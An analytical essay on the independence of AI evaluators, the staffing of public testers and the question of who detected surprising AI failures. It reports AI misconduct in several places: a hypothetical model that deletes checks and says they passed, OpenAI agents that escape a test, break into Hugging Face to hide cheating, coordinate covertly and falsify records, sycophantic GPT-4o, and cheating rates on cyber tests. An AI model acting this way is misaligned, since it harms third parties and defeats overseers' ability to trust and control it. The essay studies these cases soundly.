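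More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026. It calls on every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators who keep full editorial control over their findings. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant business with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluators find. The letter also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

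These are good rules for fees. They are less effective for access, because a company can decline to renew an invitation without saying why. The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 can't deal with the hope of future access, and that its check on employment misses recent jobs and pending job offers. Under such a rule, a company could offer an evaluator a much better-paid job during an assessment. This gap isn't evidence that anyone has used it, but it would be easy to close.

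Evaluators themselves have raised the concern about access with California legislators. In September 2026 the state adopted one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators were saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were leaving out. Her account is second-hand and she named no evaluators, but it is more credible because people rarely volunteer such a weakness in their own work.

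OpenAI's recent arrangements show how much control a company can keep over outside assessments. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, it gave three outside investigators two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. In November it announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessor's team and choose which employees they may interview. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but it takes several of these terms from the announcements themselves. Security may justify some of the restrictions, but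 an assessor who wants more time at the company has an obvious reason to avoid annoying it.

### Testing the remedies

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress by the end of 2026. Insurers have a reason to choose careful assessors, since they lose money if an assessor understates a risk they cover.

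Pooling fees would help because there are too few frontier developers for ordinary independence rules to work easily. In other fields, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An assessor that earned all its income equally from the five or so frontier developers would get 20% from each. The money should be easy to raise. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would bring in $5 million a year from a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, enough for several audits at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels.

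| Remedy | Fees | Future access | Shared staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor refuses fees | Removes the company's payment, but donors may have interests of their own | No effect | No effect |
| Flat fee paid in advance | Protects this assessment, but not the next contract | No effect | No effect |
| Pooled fund | Company no longer pays its assessor directly | No effect | No effect |
| Outside body assigns assessors | Company can't reward mildness with more work | Works only if the company must admit them | No effect |
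| Legal right of access | No effect | Company can't shut an assessor out | No effect |
| Waiting periods and limits on shareholding | No effect | No effect | Weakens the pull, but excludes some experts |
| Another team repeats the work | Makes leniency easier to detect | Same | Same |

Returning to the invented assessor shows why pooled fees don't solve the problem of access. Its gain from mild findings was

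value of one assessment × extra assessments it can expect = $200,000 × 7.5 = $1.5 million

A pooled fund changes only how much each assessment is worth to the assessor, and it doesn't reduce that to zero, because access also brings research material, influence and the attention of donors. If these are worth $100,000 per assessment to an assessor that charges nothing, it still gains $750,000 by being mild. If the fund pays per assessment, the assessor also still has a fee to lose, because it can't bill for work when the company refuses it access. But if an outside body assigns the assessor and the company must give it access, mild findings bring no extra assessments, so the assessor gains nothing from them, however much each assessment is worth.

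Gujarat had this kind of compulsion. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants didn't submit an audit in each year of the experiment, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to send in experts of its choice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the verifiers, but developers would still hire them.

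A legal right of access can't easily make a company's staff helpful, even if it forces the company to hand over documents. At Anthropic, METR relied partly on two company researchers who helped with its analysis. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Assessors with a right of access would therefore still have some reason to stay on good terms with the company, though much less than when it can refuse to have them back.

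Shared staff are the hardest problem to solve, because so many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. A recent employee could still work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction, with the connection made public. This is a reasonable compromise, but it does little about an evaluator who hopes to join the company next year. Only a waiting period or a rule against discussing jobs during an assessment would deal with that.

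### Whether public testers face the same pull

Public testers don't need fees from the companies they test. But the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI both work under voluntary agreements, so they depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the next model, much as METR does. A government office will still depend on that goodwill unless it has a legal right of access.

Public testers may also hope for a job in the industry, which recruits from the same small group of specialists and probably pays much more. There is little evidence on whether this affects what they report. The risk is plausible enough to justify holding them to the same rules on shares and job offers that private assessors should follow, but long waiting periods before taking industry jobs would make it even harder for governments to recruit.

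A public salary does not guarantee careful work either. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because the state's own inspections seemed to have failed. The regulator came to assume that the audits were unreliable and gave most of them only a cursory review. In New York, the city department took no money from the employers whose audits it examined, yet it missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff found in the same 32 documents.

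## Which tasks need a public body, and how many people they take

Several researchers think governments should divide the work by task instead of looking for one kind of assessor to do it all. A developer could run routine tests, a private firm could inspect the developer's management, and a public body could run the tests where a mistake would hurt the most people. Someone then has to decide who does each task, and the public body needs enough staff for its share.

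### How nine industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues looked for a rule by studying nine cases from industries that already have auditors. Eight are American: aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's supervision of large online platforms. In each case they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

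They then rated each industry high, medium or low on seven factors. Four of these make up what they call *criticality*:

- how uncertain the risk is;
- how badly it could hurt people outside the industry;
- how much it costs to verify a company's claims;
- how sensitive the information is that an auditor would see.

The other three are how concentrated the market is, how rare the auditor's skills are, and how much attention the public pays to the risk.

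Public bodies did more of the work where criticality and market concentration were high. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, they take part at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. Market concentration matters because an industry with a few large firms needs few audits, so a public body can keep up even if it is slow to hire.

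Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step method for governments to choose who does an audit. Governments first decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an outside assessor appointed by the government should do it. A company may choose its own auditor only if the risk is well understood and the test is standardised. Governments then consider who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms are favoured when there are many audits that reveal little sensitive information. Finally, governments match the audit to the assessors who fit the first two answers.

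For advanced AI, they conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. Testers see sensitive information in these tests. They imagine a joint team of officials, government-appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Private firms under public supervision would handle governance audits, most security audits, and black-box tests such as benchmarks. Auditors in other industries already do similar governance and security work.

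Under the first step, it is fairly clear that an assessor chosen by the developer should not be the only one looking for unknown risks. Nobody can understand a risk well before someone has described it, and such a risk has no standard test.

### What the comparison leaves out

The study records who audits in each industry but, as Stein and colleagues say, does not measure whether the auditing works. Following a theory of how organisations share work, they assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry. But they acknowledge that politics and historical accident shaped these regimes. A government that copied the regimes might therefore copy their mistakes.

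Some of the ratings use weak proxies. The study rates the uncertainty of a risk by the length of the international technical standards that cover it and the share of standards still in development. But thousands of pages of standards could equally mean that engineers understand the hazard in detail. The study rates the harm that medical software might do using an entry about accidents with dangerous goods from Britain's National Risk Register.

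When scores of low, medium and high are counted as 1, 2 and 3, credit ratings average 1.5 across the factors and nuclear cybersecurity averages 2.66. Advanced AI averages anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on what one assumes about its risks, so it could rank a little above credit ratings or above nuclear cybersecurity. The recommendation that public bodies should test AI directly therefore depends on already believing that AI is dangerous. Someone who doubts that could use the same reasoning to leave most of the work to private firms.

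Dividing the work by type of test also assumes that people know in advance which test will reveal the serious problem. An unforeseen failure could easily turn up in a routine black-box test by a private firm. The public body would hear about it only if the firm recognised its importance and had a duty to report it.

### Who should write the tests

A memo from Oxford deals with the earlier job of creating the tests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe four approaches:

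- A public body writes the test itself. It can use classified information and is independent, but this costs a lot and does little to help other testers develop.
- A public body hires outside experts to write the test with it. This adds specialist knowledge, at the price of more coordination.
- A public body, foundation or AI company funds a third party to work on its own. Several groups can then experiment and repeat one another's work, but the public body has less control over quality.
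- The developer writes the test. It has the expertise and access to do this cheaply, but it also has an interest in a favourable result.

The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among these approaches, although its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: what expertise it calls for, whether the work needs secret information, how urgent the test is, and how strong the developer's incentives are to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily someone else could verify that the test works.

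A government would first rule out anyone who can't write the test. It would then ask which of the remaining candidates could produce an effective test fastest, and which are independent enough for a risk of this size. If the fastest candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should also ask itself whether it would notice if the test didn't work.

The results favour public bodies less than one might expect. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies do white-box tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the work may require classified knowledge. For tests of whether a model helps people use biological information that is already public, they would instead fund several third parties and perhaps require companies to write tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for black-box tests of help with cyberattacks,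 because many cybersecurity experts work outside government. In June 2026 the White House chose almost the opposite for cyber risks, with a classified benchmark and a decision by the director of the NSA.

The memo can't count as independent support for the earlier study, because Merlin Stein, Robert Trager and Amin Oueslati worked on both.

### A model suspected of deceiving its overseers

Suppose a company's engineers begin to suspect that a new model deceives the people who oversee it. After one long task, it reported that all the checks had passed but didn't mention that it had deleted two of them. This could be a consistent tendency or an isolated case.

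Under the three-step logic, the investigation is critical because the harm could be large, nobody knows how common the behaviour is, and a proper check needs white-box access. That rules out an assessor chosen by the company. The second step is harder to apply. Only about five companies build models of this kind, so a public body might manage the number of investigations, but the people who know most about how this model was trained work for the company. The third step leaves a public body and a government-appointed assessor as candidates, with no basis for choosing between them.

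The Oxford criteria conflict on who should assess deception. Thurnherr and colleagues note that deception is hard to assess without looking inside the model, which favours whoever has the most access. Urgency also favours the company, because its engineers could start the same day, but its incentives are a reason not to choose it.

Verifiability is probably the memo's most important criterion here. An outside biologist can often spot a company's poor test of biological knowledge by reading the questions, but a deceptive model may pass a poor test of deception and get the same result as an honest one. This is a good reason for someone other than the company to write a second test and judge the evidence from both. The memo doesn't weight its criteria, though, so a government that cares most about speed and one that cares most about independence could both follow it and reach different conclusions.

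Both frameworks also start only after somebody suspects a problem, and neither gives anyone the job of looking for one. In this example, an engineer first had to read the transcript, notice the two missing checks and think them worth mentioning.

### How many testers a government would need

Using two methods, Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in an economy like that of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains critical and concentrated in a few firms.

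One way scales up from other regulators:

staff needed = (regulator's auditing staff ÷ industry's revenue) × AI industry's revenue

Aviation shows how the calculation works. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employed 5,140 people in its flight standards service. Its inspection and enforcement work was one of three broad areas there, so the study assigns it a third of the staff, then removes a fifth of those for enforcement. That leaves 1,370. The FAA's certification service had 1,354 people and six tasks, two of which were auditing, which adds about 452. The total is 1,822 people for an industry with revenue of about $63 billion, or 28.9 for every billion. Generative AI had American revenue of about $25 billion in 2024, so

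28.9 × 25 ≈ 723

| Regulated activity | Auditing staff | Revenue used | Staff per $1 billion | Range for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.6 | 250–400 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
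| Credit ratings | 30 | $161 billion | 0.2 | under 30 |

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are very rough. The nuclear row has an arithmetical problem, since 36 divided by 0.36 is 100, not 66.7. It also isn't comparable with the aviation row, because the study divides by what the aircraft industry earns but by what nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity. That is a much smaller sum, so the nuclear regulator looks heavily staffed by comparison.

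Revenue is a poor measure of how much testing AI systems need. If every developer doubled its prices and sold as much as before, the revenue-based formula would double the number of testers, even though the models would be no more dangerous.

The other way starts from the tests. Stein and colleagues asked experts how many people each part of an assessment would take. The 11 who replied came from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits. They estimated that, if criticality is high, a white-box investigation of one model for behaviour such as deception would take 10 to 100 people for a month. They gave the same range for expert red-teaming, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. They thought judging the evidence would take another 3 to 20 people, and managing the project 2 to 5.

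Together these come to between 45 and 425 person-months for each model. If the leading developers released 12 major models a year between them, testing them all would take 45 to 425 people working full-time. Adding up the ends of the ranges exaggerates the spread, because the estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. Even so, "hundreds" is plausible by this method, though not proven. This is the better of the two methods because it at least counts work that someone would have to do.

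### What the public testers have

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to these numbers. It reports more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025 as part of a £2 billion plan for AI. The plan's funding covers four financial years, 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine, so AISI's share averages £60 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period this money covers.

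Britain pays its testers well by civil service standards. One of the institute's job advertisements, reposted on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered senior technical staff £125,000 to £145,000, of which £68,770 was base salary and the rest a special allowance for technical talent.

The American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for this year, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. It also notes that the developers'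 documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that the American testers found.

The administration's 2027 budget request would raise the centre's funding to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts in the wider programme that includes the centre, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte said at a hearing that he thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty".

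If each tester costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and office expenses, a $10 million budget would pay for 33 testers, with nothing left for computing power. Obernolte's $100 million would pay for 333, and the 723 testers in the aviation estimate would cost about $217 million.

The American centre has other problems that money wouldn't solve. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre's mandate is also a poor fit for exploratory search. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and a risk can't be demonstrated before anyone has found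 it.

The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. It has stronger legal powers than the other two, but many of its staff write guidance, fund research or promote the use of AI, so far fewer can test a model. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with evaluating risks from general-purpose models. This resembles the Oxford memo's second approach, in which a public body hires experts to work with it.

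### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

A regulator with too few people has to rely on companies for some of its checks. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that this can go badly wrong even in aviation, which Stein and colleagues rank second among nine industries for public involvement.

Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In response, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how it handled. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual didn't describe it.

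American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The delegated work included approving MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software.

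The FAA missed several important facts. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. The safety analysis also assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds if MCAS activated wrongly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds and had called the result catastrophic. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report, some Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency.

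The committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA's grossly insufficient oversight. In 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that people at the FAA knew about MCAS, but the information reached separate groups in fragments, so nobody could see what the whole system might do. The panel thought that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, the agency would probably have examined it more closely, because it used the tail in a way the rules were not written to cover.

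More inspectors alone would not have solved this. The FAA had well over a thousand auditing staff and the legal power to demand almost anything, but the people who knew what to demand worked for Boeing. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if one team reviewed a model's cyber abilities, another its written reasoning and a third the company's monitoring, and nobody combined the results. It could also approve a model based on tests of an earlier, weaker version.

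Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and never overpower the pilot. The aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020, after 20 months on the ground. That December, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now individually approve the employees who act for it, and managers who improperly pressure these employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review critical design features, including the assumptions about how pilots will react to them, before delegating the remaining checks.

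### The case for delegating anyway

Congress had a reason to keep delegation. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the acting head of the FAA, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and that the FAA should improve it. Most of the checks on an aircraft's millions of parts are routine, and inspectors who spent their days on them would have less time for unfamiliar software.

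This argument is also strong for AI, where there are fewer public testers and the gap between what developers know and what the regulator knows is even wider. A company can repeat standard benchmarks, and an outside firm can confirm that it did so honestly, without taking up the time of a few dozen government specialists. Stein and colleagues likewise advise public testers to concentrate on critical audits and to review a selection of audits done by others. They also suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms that a public body could call in when a new model or risk appears.

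The 2020 law divides the tasks in a workable way, letting companies check what is familiar while the regulator looks first at what is new. This rule is harder to apply to AI because much about each new model is unfamiliar, and the developer is usually the one who knows which parts are. It would help to require developers to report major changes and unexplained results, whether or not they think these matter. Under such a requirement, Boeing's engineers would have had to tell the FAA about the simulator test in 2012, four years before the company made the software stronger.

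## Who found the failures that came as a surprise

A Boeing pilot saw the danger in a simulator years before the 737 MAX crashes, but nobody told the FAA. AI companies have also had early evidence of a failure and either not recognised it or not passed it to someone who could act on it. The best-documented example comes from OpenAI.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face noticed first. Its monitoring software uses a language model to pick out real threats from many harmless alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an intruder. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first recorded action to 9 July and the last to 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

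Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model they ran on. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

By then OpenAI had missed several chances to see the problem coming. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates:

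- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents in a way nobody had intended, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents had knocked out an internal system, a second alert led staff to signs of a serious compromise. They took the system offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
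- On 19 July a third alert pointed to unexpected activity inside OpenAI's own network. The next day, staff found evidence that linked their agents to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's own findings supported the link.

OpenAI made the connection 12 days after the main events began on 8 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and about 55 days after one of its own teams first saw signs. The alert that led OpenAI to make the connection was about activity that had played no part in the attack.

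OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Hacking is also hard to notice during a hacking test, because everyone expects suspicious activity. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later ran an automatic reviewer, one of the safeguards from its products, over records of the attack, and the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had the access and the tools to catch the problem, but it wasn't using them where the problem occurred.

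Testing by outsiders before release would not have covered most of it either, because the model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. METR evaluated the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published a summary on 26 June.

### Six days and seven questions

OpenAI let three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the examination with unusual candor.

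They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how well its safeguards worked, and how well it had investigated and planned its repairs. It also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

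A day before the agreement, METR had argued that a full inquiry should cover those last three subjects. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thought investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

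OpenAI extended the investigators' time on site from two days to six, over three visits, because the investigators had noted in their drafts that the data had gaps. They began with about 285 records of individual agents and ended with about 1,300. They did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent.

They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either.

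OpenAI could remove anything non-public from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had more than 100, so they had to paraphrase some of the rest.

The amount of material was a bigger obstacle. Many of the records were several million tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the 1,300 records had averaged only one million tokens, reading them all would have taken one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

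AI did most of the reading, using OpenAI credits worth about $400,000. The investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often accepted an agent's own account of what it was doing. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but could not rule this out. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

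Even so, the inquiry corrected the public account. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could hide their cheating. Better protection of the answers would therefore have done little to remove the reason for the break-in.

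### A precedent, but how independent?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted records and answered their questions at a very busy time. Without their work, the public would have had only the company's account of how its agents behaved.

Critics think the terms were too restrictive for the inquiry to count as independent. Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the new details were scary but the limits of the investigation were "terrifying". In an article about OpenAI's later agreements with assessors, Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what investigators examine.

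Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI raised the more basic objection that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. They want a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence. That body could still work with outside experts such as METR. Companies may object that this would expose their secrets, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, notes that assessors already get access to nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

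Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from the investigators themselves. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The hope of future access therefore had some influence, even though METR took no fee.

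Both judgements seem right to me as far as they go, but they concern different things.

The inquiry is good evidence on most of its seven questions. But it did not examine why OpenAI missed the warnings between May and July, which matters most in deciding how far to rely on developers to find risks in their own systems. The public has only OpenAI's account of why it missed them.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

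On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that unexpectedly made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model endorsing harmful and delusional statements. Users noticed almost at once and posted examples online. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In its account the following month, OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the test results and user feedback. It later called this the wrong decision.

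Researchers had been publishing studies of sycophancy for years, so the failure was already known, though it was new to OpenAI's release process. The trial with users may have hidden it, because people often like being flattered. The testers' unease was better evidence than the favourable score, but harder to defend in a meeting.

Users found the problem fast because so many of them were looking at the same thing. They are much less likely to notice a failure in which a model flatters them personally over several months. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' reprint of a late-2025 New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI was by then facing five wrongful-death lawsuits.

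### Rivals, METR and a public tester

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, such as requests for help with drugs or weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

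Each company tested the other's models with tests it had built for its own, so the models faced tests that were unfamiliar to them. A rival has the skill and computing power to do this well and no reason to be lenient. It may have a reason to exaggerate the failures it finds, but the prospect of being tested in return probably discourages that. The exchange also came late, since GPT-4.1 had gone on sale in April and GPT-4o nearly a year before that.

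METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined models inside four companies. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or trying to hide what they had done. The companies had given METR a lot of non-public information, so their own staff may well have noticed many of these incidents first. METR's contribution was to present them together, which gave readers reason to suspect a common cause.

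The UK AI Security Institute also compared cheating across models in its cyber tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five leading models the institute tested tried to cheat, in 8% to 14% of attempts. thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* puts the rate at 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In at least half of its attempts to cheat, Sol recognised the rule and broke it anyway. To find this, someone has to check how the model got its answer, not only whether it succeeded.

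Developers and METR had already reported cheating, but the institute showed how common it was across companies, in the same month that the Hugging Face attack became public. The published rates were a warning about the models' tendencies, and no one could have used them to detect that a particular group of agents was loose.

OpenAI had noticed the tendency too. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the attack, it disclosed that a model it was using internally kept trying to get around its restrictions. OpenAI had taken the model offline while it developed more protections. Here a developer's own search succeeded, although thezvi objects that OpenAI dealt with the symptoms and left the cause in place.

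### Reports from people nobody invited

Some people who find failures have no agreement with the developer. In July 2023 a team of researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word over and over could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. ChatGPT had launched more than seven months earlier, but it rarely did this in normal use, so ordinary tests had made it look much safer than it was. The researchers told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing.

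That team knew how to report a flaw and had well-known employers, but many people who find flaws have neither advantage. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that reporting of AI flaws lags far behind reporting of software flaws. A researcher may not know whom to tell, and may risk a banned account or a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service. A flaw in one company's model may also affect models from other companies, which might never hear about it.

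They propose three remedies. Researchers would use a standard report form, so that companies could reproduce a flaw and judge its importance more easily. Companies would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who search in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. These changes would be cheap compared with an audit. The main cost would be sorting through the reports, many of which would be mistaken or trivial.

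Uninvited researchers also found another place where OpenAI's agents had communicated. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that the agents had used an obscure German wiki since May and left roughly 18,000 messages there. The researchers made this public around the start of September, after OpenAI's technical report and the outside inquiry had come out.

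OpenAI may have known already. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki from the company but would not say when it arrived. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or the researchers noticed first.

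### What the public record leaves out

Developers are probably better at finding flaws than the known cases suggest, because outsiders rarely hear about flaws that a company finds and fixes before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has seen of models gaming their training or tests. Almost none of those fixes would appear in a list of famous failures.

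Suppose a system has 100 flaws. The developer finds 90, repairs them and publishes five of them. Outsiders find the other ten and publish them all. The public record then contains 15 flaws, and outsiders get credit for two-thirds of them, although the developer found 90% of the total.

The record can also make developers look better than they are, because they can keep quiet about failures that outsiders never see. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune reports that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is hard to know when the public would have learned of those cases if OpenAI's had not come out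 first.

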